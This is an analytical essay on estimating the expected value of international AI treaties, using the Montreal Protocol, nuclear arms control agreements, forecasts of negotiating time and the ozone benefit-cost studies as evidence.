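# Estimating the Impact of AI Treaties from the Record of Ozone and Arms Control Agreements

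## What it means to judge an AI treaty by past treaties

An AI treaty is an agreement between states, formal or informal, that limits or supervises the development or use of advanced artificial intelligence. Most proposals would regulate AI systems above some threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to build them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these proposals and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. It also reports a common complaint among researchers that many existing international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. There is thus very little record of what limits on AI do, so people who want evidence look to other fields. They most often turn to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer,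 and the agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons.

The simplest argument from past treaties is that a treaty worked before, so a new one probably will too. For example, after governments agreed to stop making chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, production collapsed and the layer began to recover.

This reasoning has some merit, but "worked" and "probably" leave a lot unstated. Someone chose the ozone treaty as the comparison, and could have chosen a treaty that failed. Production of the chemicals might also have fallen somewhat without the treaty. And "probably" could refer to the chance that governments will agree on anything, or to the chance that an agreement will do some good once it exists. A past treaty can be good evidence about one of these chances and no evidence about the other.

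### The ozone and nuclear agreements

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once put into refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone, the gas that screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Its first version was fairly modest, requiring developed countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. The protocol's procedures mattered more, because they let members tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list without ratifying a new treaty. Members did so in 1990 and again in 1992, when they required developed countries to end nearly all CFC production by 1996. Developing countries got ten extra years, plus a fund that paid the added cost of switching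 to substitutes. Members could not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, which made staying out expensive. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined, and published valuations put the benefits at many times the costs.

The nuclear agreements form a patchier series. In 1972 the two superpowers froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted defences against such missiles. Their leaders signed further limits in 1979, but the US Senate never approved them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and allowed each side to inspect the other's compliance. The START treaty of 1991 cut long-range arsenals to 6,000 warheads a side under its own counting rules. The United States withdrew from the missile defence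 treaty in 2002 and from the intermediate-range treaty in 2019. New START, the last pact in the series, expired in February 2026 (Brandon Sun, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

### Priors, baselines and effect sizes

Suppose a family wants to know how long its new kitchen will take. It can list the tasks and add up the days. This is an inside view, an estimate from the details of the case. Or it can ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took. This is an outside view, an estimate from the record of similar cases. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the past cases that give the family its starting estimate. That estimate is a prior, a probability or range of values held before considering the evidence specific to the case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in the late 1970s that planners correct their optimism this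 way, and in the 2000s the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into reference-class forecasting, a procedure for estimating the costs of large construction projects.

Forecasters often take their prior from the base rate, meaning how frequently events of the kind have happened, and then update it with distinctive information about the case (the inside view), as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues explain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. How much the update adds seems to depend on the subject. In Tetlock's earlier project on expert political judgment, experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates on leader turnover, policy changes and economic indicators. But when Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting which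 countries would acquire nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes to national borders. This is weak evidence, because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to deliberate, but it is at least a reason not to dismiss the inside view on a matter close to arms control.

An analyst who uses a past treaty as a reference case also needs to know what the treaty changed. The effect size is the measured difference that a treaty made to an outcome, in whatever unit the study used, such as tonnes of CFCs, warheads or cases of skin cancer. It depends on a counterfactual baseline, which is what the analyst assumes would have happened without the treaty. In an invented case, states emit 100 units of a pollutant before a treaty and 40 units after it, so the naive effect is 60 units. If a cheaper substitute was coming onto the market and emissions would have fallen to 70 units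 without the treaty, the effect is only 30. The 70 can't be observed and has to come from a model or a judgement, so two competent studies of the same treaty can differ by a large factor solely because they use different baselines.

If a study can put a money value on every cost and benefit, it may report a benefit-cost ratio, which is total benefits divided by total costs. The ratio is useful for comparing policies, but it doesn't show their scale. A treaty that yields $20 million in benefits for $1 million and one that yields $20 trillion for $1 trillion both have a ratio of 20.

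### Five factors

It helps to break the value of a proposed treaty into parts and to check the historical evidence against each part separately. This text uses one formula throughout:

expected net value = a × h × e × L − C

- a is the chance that states agree the treaty and bring it into force.
- h is the fraction of the relevant period for which the treaty then holds.
- e is its effectiveness, the share of expected harm that it removes while in force.
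- L is the harm to expect over the period if there is no treaty.
- C is the treaty's expected cost.

The first three are shares, so a and h lie between 0 and 1. Effectiveness (e) cannot exceed 1 but can be zero or negative. It would be negative if an AI treaty left the world worse off than no treaty, which might happen if the treaty pushed development out of supervised companies and into secret programmes.

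Suppose, for illustration, that L is 1,000 units of harm, a is 0.2, h is 0.5, e is 0.4 and C is 10. The treaty is then expected to avert 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 units, for a net value of 30. If e is really 0.1, the averted harm drops to 10 and the treaty only breaks even. If e is 0.9, the net value is 80. An analyst who borrowed e from a very successful treaty could therefore get every other number right and still estimate a net value of 80 when the true value is zero.

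A mistake about a does less damage of this kind. Most of a treaty's costs arise only if states agree to it, so C already includes the chance of agreement and falls along with the benefits when a is low. A low a means that a good treaty is unlikely to be agreed, but it is rarely a reason not to pursue one unless the negotiations are expensive or crowd out something better.

The factor h is easy to misjudge because small yearly risks add up. Tetlock and colleagues give the standard formula for cumulative risk, in which an event with a constant and independent chance f each year has a 1 − (1 − f)^T chance of happening at least once in T years. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war comes to 63.4% over a century. By the same formula, a treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 64% chance of collapsing within twenty years. But h is the expected share of the period during which the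 treaty holds. For this treaty, h is just over 0.6 because many of the collapses come late, so the treaty is worth more than its high chance of collapse might suggest.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the harm is spread evenly over the period and that the factors are independent. If nearly all the danger falls in the third year, a treaty that lapses after the second averts almost nothing, however good it was, so h would have to be weighted towards the dangerous years. The factors also depend on one another. States find it easier to agree on weak terms than on strong ones, so a high a will often come with a low e. They may also agree only once the danger has become obvious, in which case the treaties that come into force are disproportionately those with a large L. The safest practice is to fix the terms of one particular treaty, estimate a for those terms, and then estimate h, e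 and L assuming that states have agreed to them.

A proposed treaty shows how the letters apply in practice. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards AI far smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, track AI chips, and restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. On *a*, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. For *L*, they start from many experts' estimate of around a 10% chance of human extinction from future AI, and they think AI developers are not on course to solve the problem in time.

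The estimates relevant to e are more interesting because they depend on who joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese agreement without global enforcement would last until the next closest country caught up, likely a couple of years. They believe the full agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but warn that advances in AI could erode it. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. The halt might also have to last for decades, which sets a demanding standard for h. Under C, the draft lists forgone benefits from AI, some new opportunities for authoritarian rule, the loss of the American lead, the risk that inspections leak sensitive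 information, and losses to industry and financial markets.

The two historical cases provide evidence about different letters. A benefit-cost study of the Montreal Protocol values a treaty that already exists, so a is 1 by construction and the result provides no evidence about whether states will agree on AI. It does provide evidence about e, for CFCs. For help with a, one would look instead to the history of how governments reached the agreement. The nuclear treaties are useful for h because their start and end dates are known. The missile defence treaty lasted thirty years, and the intermediate-range treaty about as long. They are much less useful for e, because the harm at issue was nuclear war and no one can count the wars the treaties prevented, even though inspectors could count missiles.

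Ozone data can't be used to estimate L, the harm uncontrolled AI would do, because that harm depends on AI itself. The cost of replacing a refrigerant is also a poor guide to the cost of giving up or delaying the benefits of advanced AI.

### The diplomacy of late 2026

The exercise has some urgency because governments are now discussing agreements of this kind. In September 2026 the White House said that a US-Chinese "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026); "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The dialogue is meant to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19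 November. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026), but at the same talks he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI as the centrepiece of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the technology serves the public and stays out of the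 hands of bad actors.

Unlike the ozone and nuclear treaties, none of the four guardrails specifies a quantity to cap. At the Shenzhen meeting, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents also issued a joint statement on nuclear weapons, and there too principles were easier to agree on than limits. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that the presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but laid out no steps towards limiting their arsenals. According to The Korea Times, Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

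In the formula, both a (the chance of adoption) and e (effectiveness) depend on the kind of AI treaty. A compact of principles has a decent chance of adoption within a year or two but may remove only a small share of the harm. A verified cap on training compute could remove far more, but at present its adoption looks much less likely. The Montreal Protocol's success is evidence about binding limits backed by trade penalties, so it would be a mistake to multiply its effectiveness by the chance that leaders will sign something like the Manchester Compact.

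## How analysts of AI governance have used past agreements as numbers

Hardly anyone has made that mistake in print, because hardly anyone has tried to use a past treaty's effectiveness to estimate an AI treaty's. People who write about AI governance often cite past agreements, but mostly as analogies or as a source of ideas for treaty clauses. A few have drawn figures from them, mainly on how long treaties take to negotiate and what their clauses contain.

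Analysts can use the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an analogy, a source of design details or a source of numbers. As an analogy, it shows that bitter rivals once agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, so rivalry alone doesn't rule out a deal on AI. For design details, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate. Someone drafting an AI treaty might want inspectors outside data centres on similar terms. A forecaster could use the treaty's lifespan of about thirty years as a first guess at how long an AI treaty would last.

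Using a number from a missile treaty as an estimate for an AI treaty requires the two to be much more similar than drawing an analogy between them does. The number is a sensible first guess only if both treaties belong in the same reference class, and that claim needs an argument.

### The nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles and reports, then checked the reference lists of the works that qualified. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, which Hatz defined broadly to include Cold War arms races and deterrence theory. Hatz excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works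 that made no recommendation for AI.

The 43 works address four problem areas. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, including the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret and the Baruch Plan, a postwar American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Others deal with security strategy. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, adapts the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under it, each state would hold back from seeking AI dominance because its rivals could attack its AI infrastructure. A third group covers international institutions and agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, is the favourite model in this group and a frequent target of criticism. The newest work looks at safety regulation within countries and borrows from the rules for nuclear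 power plants and from nuclear liability law.

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear weapons. Critics often object that the two are too different for the comparison to help, since AI is mostly software, is developed mainly by private companies, and has uses across the whole economy. Hatz replies that analysts can use the analogy's vocabulary (deterrence, stability, arms race) to describe differences as well as similarities. They can also draw warnings from it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like a way to cement American dominance, and an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead is likely to meet similar resistance. Finally, Hatz says the analogy makes radical ideas discussable, since serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt.

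This is a fair defence of the analogy, but it doesn't justify borrowing numbers. An analyst who concludes from the Baruch Plan that states won't sign away their chance to catch up can be right even if AI and plutonium have little in common. Borrowing an effect size requires the two cases to be alike in whatever produced the effect. Hatz makes much the same distinction, noting that direct transfer of a policy would require the cases to be more alike than the other functions do.

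Hatz reports no work among the 43 that estimates how much a nuclear agreement lowered the risk of war, or how much a similar agreement would lower the risk from AI. The closest thing is a rough rate of leaks that the philosopher Toby Ord draws from espionage rather than from treaties. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and Ord infers that key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even under equally strong security, which would leave a leading team little time to work on safety before its rivals caught up.

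The absence is decent evidence that few such estimates exist, but it isn't conclusive, because Hatz was looking for lessons more than estimates, covered only the nuclear domain and finished in August 2025. Some of the reviewed authors also explain why an estimate would be hard to produce. Ord points out that history has no direct counterfactuals. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the attempts at international control in the 1940s, note that they had only one case to work with.

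Newer writing of this kind can include numbers and still argue by analogy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens its three warnings for the age of AI with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. These figures illustrate how close two sides can come and still disagree, but they don't help anyone decide how often to inspect a data centre.

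### Treaties as a source of design details

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements, including the IAEA, the START treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention. It describes each one's purpose and powers, who governed it and who broke it. It draws lessons for people who draft treaties, such as the need for verification. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it that defectors eventually exposed. The paper does not try to estimate how much harm any of the five arrangements prevented.

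Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 it brought together about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students for two days to work out what the data might mean for AI. For a paper on inspections, Andersson Sundén and colleagues at the university used 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties. In bilateral treaties the two parties inspect each other 95% of the time, whereas in multilateral treaties 47.4% of the mechanisms use inspectors from an institution. The team concluded that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring of computing power and on-site visits when something looks odd. They did not address whether states could agree on such a treaty. The percentages show that negotiators of multilateral treaties have often chosen institutional inspectors, but not that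 these inspectors catch more cheating.

Another team at the same event produced scores that look much more like a measure of effectiveness. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) rates 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six features, including the number of inspection mechanisms and the depth of access. The team chose the weights, and users of its online tool can change them. The first START treaty scores 58.69, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran 48.82 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82.

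These scores don't measure e or h. The Iran deal took effect in 2016 and the United States left it in 2018, while no state has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention. IAEA inspectors reported that Iran complied at first, whereas the Soviet Union violated the convention. In this pair, the better-verified agreement therefore had better compliance but lasted a much shorter time. Estimating e from compliance would also require knowing what Iran would have built without the deal and how much harm would have followed.

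The same problem affects attempts to sort past agreements into successes and failures. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reviews attempts at arms control from antiquity onwards. It counts an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used. The ban on permanently blinding lasers passes this test, while past attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities fail it. A success rate calculated from this list would measure how often attempts restrained states, not how much harm they prevented. The report acknowledges that many successful bans cover weapons that weren't especially effective. States may have given up little that they wanted, in which case even complete restraint could have prevented little harm.

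The design literature has produced one useful figure on costs. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied how states checked compliance with nuclear treaties and asked whether similar checks could work for AI training on specialised chips. Baker's back-of-the-envelope calculations suggest that the direct cost of inspections would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards, provided that the rules covered only compute-intensive development in data centres and that engineers first developed secure and affordable ways of checking the chips. This is the closest the literature comes to a historical value for C, but it covers only a small part of C because it leaves out the forgone benefits of AI.

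### A forecast of negotiating time

The clearest case of past treaties being used as numbers is a 2023 forecast by Oliver Guest of the research group Rethink Priorities. Guest considered an agreement called CHARTS, under which the United States, China and other countries would regulate AI training runs to prevent catastrophes from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Guest forecast how long the United States and China would take to sign after a "risk awareness moment", after which concern about extreme risks from AI is so high that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The forecast is conditional on the two countries negotiating seriously and no catastrophe occurring before they sign.

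Guest took the outside view first and averaged five reference classes:

| Reference class | Weight | Mean time (years) | Weight × time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms agreements between the US and the USSR or Russia | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
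| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |

The last column adds up to 4.54 years. Guest then used the inside view to lower the estimate to four years, with a 90% interval from two to eight, mainly because leaders who feared a catastrophe would want to move fast. Guest kept the adjustment small partly because the same leaders might stall to keep their options open while they learned which safety measures worked best.

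The outside view depends heavily on one row, the safeguards class, which has a fifth of the weight but supplies two fifths of the total. Without it, the other rows sum to 2.66 years, and dividing by their combined weight of 0.8 gives 3.3 years. The exact weights matter much less, since five equal weights would give 4.6 years.

It's debatable whether the safeguards class belongs. Durations for the nuclear weapons agreements run from the start of formal negotiations to signature, and those for the multilateral classes run from the first written proposal to signature. Durations for safeguards agreements run from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the date its agreement with the IAEA came into force, so they include any delay before negotiations began and the time taken to ratify. But safeguards agreements settle what inspectors may see inside civilian facilities, which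 would be a large part of an agreement like CHARTS and could easily be the slow part. An analyst who drops the class but still estimates four years has to explain why an AI agreement would take longer than the remaining classes suggest, and the argument about frightened leaders implies that it would be faster.

The estimate also has smaller problems. The fifth class is a subset of the fourth, so some agreements count twice. Guest acknowledges this and warns that it makes the 90% range of the weighted average, 2.1 to 9.4 years, too narrow. The table as first published also showed the longest time in each class instead of the mean, an error Guest later corrected. All five classes contain only agreements that states eventually reached, so the 4.5-year estimate is not evidence of how likely states are to reach an agreement.

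Guest looked for a reference class for that chance but couldn't find a good one, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset on what share of proposed agreements states go on to make. Guest therefore relied on judgement, multiplying a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would agree informally on what they wanted from China by a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would follow, to get about 40%. Both figures assume that policy elites and the public in both countries are already alarmed and that advocates push hard for the agreement. Guest believed the benefits would be large but mostly did not try to assess them.

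The effect of negotiating time depends on when the danger comes. If the danger is spread evenly over the twenty years after the risk awareness moment, an agreement that takes effect as soon as it is signed could cover at most 90% of it if signed after two years, and at most 60% if signed after eight. If all the danger falls within the first five years, those limits fall to 60% and zero. Negotiating time therefore limits h. It also affects a, because states may run out of time to agree.

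Yadav later used the four-year figure in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, to estimate whether there would be enough time for a risk awareness moment and then a CHARTS agreement before such an agreement stopped being useful. Yadav first guessed that negotiations would take one or two years, but adopted Guest's figure because Guest had studied the question at greater length. Yadav concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of enough time. (This 40% is unrelated to Guest's, which was the chance of serious negotiations.) The estimate relied on a review of forecasts in which the median date for AI with an economic impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was 2045. That date now looks late, and an earlier one would lower the 40%.

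Yadav reused the point estimate of about four years without the reference classes behind it, so a reader couldn't tell that it relies on how long rich countries took to arrange nuclear inspections. Deferring to the more thorough study was reasonable, but because Yadav's estimate comes from that study, the two forecasts are only one piece of evidence.

Yadav also came closer than Guest to estimating what the agreement would achieve, giving a 75% chance that a well-enforced version would significantly delay transformative AI. Yadav used no past treaty to reach that figure. The estimate also doesn't measure the share of harm the agreement would remove, which depends partly on what people do with the extra time.

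If the diplomacy of autumn 2026 counts as a risk awareness moment, which is debatable, Guest's forecast would place a signed agreement around 2030, with an interval from 2028 to 2034.

### Notice periods and oversight clauses

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, worked in the opposite order, deriving a figure from facts about AI and then checking how unusual it was. The figure was the notice a state should have to give before leaving an agreement that caps training compute. Finke imagined a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members would want time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, so Finke recommended four months' notice. A member that gave notice when construction began would then be free of the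 cap by the time the outsider's data centre was ready.

A four-month notice period for withdrawal is at the 28th percentile among the 86 international agreements in a dataset by Koremenos and Nau, which is fairly short but well within normal practice. The four months was derived from the time it takes to build a data centre, so a different percentile would not have changed it. The comparison is meant to reassure negotiators that the term isn't unusual, and Finke ranks precedent last among four criteria for an exit condition, below accuracy, sovereignty and verifiability. Finke's survey of individual treaties shows how much notice periods vary: three months in New START, six in the first START treaty, a year in the Paris Agreement on climate change and two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

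A notice period affects h only slightly, because it keeps a treaty in force for just a few months after a member decides to leave, and four months is about 3% of a decade. How often states decide to leave matters far more. Finke's survey doesn't estimate this, but it contains some relevant data. Only North Korea has used the exit clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 190 members, and no state has used that of the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and has twice given notice under the Paris Agreement. A forecaster would have to decide which of these an AI treaty most resembles. If it were essentially a bargain between the United States and China, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seems the closest match, and that agreement ended when one party left.

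*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, provides the broadest count from the Uppsala event. It sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how compliance is monitored. From most to least oversight, the agreements let an independent body check compliance, have states report on themselves, let states only raise concerns with one another, or have no oversight at all. The last group is the largest, with nearly 40% of the total. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

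Used as a prior, this gives an arms control agreement picked at random a roughly 40% chance of lacking any oversight. The figure is rough because it comes from a two-day exercise and treats an agreement from 1817 as equal to START. It also depends on the period chosen, since a forecaster who relies on the past 25 years would expect verified agreements to be much rarer than one who starts from the 1990s. The figure describes treaty texts, not results, and an agreement with no oversight can work well if satellites can spot violations or if states have little interest in the weapon. Still, the count gives a historical reason to estimate a and e for the same terms, since states have often agreed on arms control without agreeing on any way to check it.

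States that sign a treaty do not always ratify it. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, used the same 128 agreements to study the gap between signing and ratification, which they put at 27% for the Outer Space Treaty. They tested whether intrusive verification, dispute procedures or the number of parties could explain such gaps and found no statistically significant relationship. Based on individual cases and earlier research, they suspect that the explanation lies in domestic politics, such as the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in the US Senate.

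This is mildly encouraging for people who want a strict AI treaty, since demanding terms don't seem to have put states off ratifying. But the comparison could include only agreements that states had already signed. If strict terms usually stop a treaty before anyone signs it, that effect would not appear in these data. The 27% would also be a poor estimate of the chance that the United States or China in particular fails to ratify.

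### Where effectiveness estimates come from instead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents one of the more detailed models of an AI agreement, a pause in frontier development by the United States and China. Gan, an economist, cites the US-Soviet arms limits, the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement early on to show that rivals have cooperated before, but does not use any of them to set the model's parameters.

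The risk figures in the model come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if AI development runs at full speed, and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The drop of 35 percentage points is 47% of the original risk, so e would be about 0.47 if catastrophe is the only harm that counts. Gan says explicitly that these figures are judgements used as illustrative inputs, not estimates of the real risk, and also tries a starting risk of 25%. The 47% reduction is for government regulation of companies, and an international treaty could reduce the risk by more or less.

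Gan's figures that bear on h also come from the model. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier and the less time its rival has to respond. In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation remains sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes cooperation unsustainable from the start. The scenario Gan tests calls for a five-year pause. Gan doesn't compare these durations with the actual lifetimes of arms control treaties.

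No published study of AI appears to estimate e from what past treaties achieved. There are some near misses. The economist Charles Jones assumes a value for the effectiveness of spending on AI risk, and the research group CEARCH has put numbers on efforts to limit nuclear arsenals, but for nuclear war and not for AI. Sorted by factor, the record looks like this:

| Factor | Taken from past agreements | Taken from elsewhere |
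|---|---|---|
| a, chance of agreement | Guest's negotiating time; the ratification gap in Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Guest's 40% chance of serious negotiations (judgement) |
| h, share of the period it holds | Finke's percentile for notice periods | Gan's 18.9 months (model) |
| e, effectiveness | Nothing found | The fall from 75% to 40% in Gan (scenario judgement) |
| L, harm without a treaty | Nothing found | Expert opinion and scenarios about AI |
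| C, cost | Baker's comparison of inspection costs | Judgement about forgone benefits of AI |

The blank for L is appropriate, but the blank for e is more surprising because researchers have measured the effects of many treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 synthesis, pooled 224 quantitative evaluations, which the team found by going through 24,096 records, according to the lead author's account for Democracy Without Borders. It concluded that most treaties had failed in this way, except for those on trade and finance and those with enforcement mechanisms. An analyst could use this to set a prior for e near zero for an AI treaty without enforcement and somewhat higher for one with it. Nobody seems to have done so, perhaps with good reason, since few of those treaties resemble a cap on training compute.

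Analysts have thus used history most where uncertainty is comparatively modest. Guest's interval for negotiating time, two to eight years, spans a factor of four, but there is no agreement even on the sign of e. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) implies a negative e or a very large C, whereas people who draft AI treaties must believe that e is well above zero.

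## What the ozone benefit-cost ratios measure

The Montreal Protocol is a natural place to look for the missing estimate of e, because economists have put money values on what it achieved. Official American figures from 1988 imply that the treaty's benefits were about 170 times its costs, while a Canadian study from 1997 implies a ratio of about 2. Neither calculation contains an obvious mistake. The ratios differ because the analysts priced different harms, looked different distances ahead, and valued different versions of the treaty.

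### Two valuations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to compare costs and benefits before it could write the treaty's limits into American regulations. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) covers the original 1987 terms, which halved CFC use and froze the use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. It includes only American costs and benefits. EPA assumed that without controls CFC use would grow until 2050 and that half the ozone layer would be gone by 2075. The extra ultraviolet light would cause 3.74 million additional skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075. With the treaty, there would be 90,000 additional deaths.

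EPA valued each avoided death at $3 million, let that value rise with incomes, and discounted future amounts at 2% a year. This made the avoided deaths worth $3,440 billion. Preventing non-fatal cancers, cataracts, and damage to crops, fish, plastics and harbours added $135 billion, so avoided deaths make up 96% of the $3,575 billion total. The $21 billion cost estimate assumes that industry adopts substitutes quickly. If industry adopts them slowly, the cost rises to $40 billion and the benefit-cost ratio falls to about 89.

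For the treaty's tenth anniversary, the Canadian government commissioned a study of its global effects. Smith, Vodden and colleagues (1997), in *Avantages et coûts mondiaux du Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances*, valued the treaty as members had strengthened it by 1995. They estimated benefits of $238 billion for fisheries, $191 billion for farming and $30 billion for building materials. They also estimated that the treaty would prevent about 333,500 deaths from skin cancer and 129 million cases of cataracts, but left these out of the dollar total. Environment Canada's summary, *Le bon choix au bon moment* (1997), explains that there is no universally accepted value for a human life, so the net benefit understates the treaty's worth.

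| | EPA | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits to | United States | World |
| Version of the treaty | 1987 | As amended by 1995 |
| Period | Costs to 2075, deaths to 2165 | 1987 to 2060 |
| Discount rate | 2% | 5% |
| Skin cancer deaths avoided | 3.65 million | 333,500 |
| Value of an avoided death | $3 million, rising with incomes | None |
| Benefits in money | $3,575 billion (1985 dollars) | $459 billion (1997 dollars) |
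| Costs | $21 billion | $235 billion |
| Ratio | 170 | 2 |

### Why the ratios differ so much

Removing health benefits from the American figures closes most of the gap. EPA's estimate of the remaining benefits was $58 billion, or 2.8 times the costs, which is close to the Canadian result.

The lower, Canadian ratio isn't necessarily more careful, because it counts only environmental benefits. EPA warned that its own estimates of these benefits were much less certain than its health estimates, and it based its figures for crops and fish on a few studies of soybeans and anchovies. Smith and colleagues got more than half of their total from fisheries, which they extrapolated from preliminary American data.

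*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) adds health benefits to the Canadian figures, using the economist Scott Barrett's estimates of $333 billion for avoided deaths and $339 billion for non-fatal cancers and cataracts. This raises the ratio to 4.8. The estimate for deaths assumes about $1 million for each one avoided, and tripling that to $3 million raises the ratio only to 7.7, so the value assigned to each death avoided doesn't explain much of the remaining gap.

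The number of deaths explains more of the difference. EPA counted eleven times as many avoided deaths in the United States alone as Smith and colleagues counted in the whole world. The time horizon is probably the main reason. Skin cancers take decades to develop, and the worst ozone loss would have come late in the twenty-first century. Smith and colleagues stopped in 2060, whereas EPA followed everyone born before 2075 to the end of their lives. After discounting, the deaths EPA counted as avoided are worth an average of $0.94 million each. By a rough calculation using EPA's assumptions, that is the present value of a death in about 2110.

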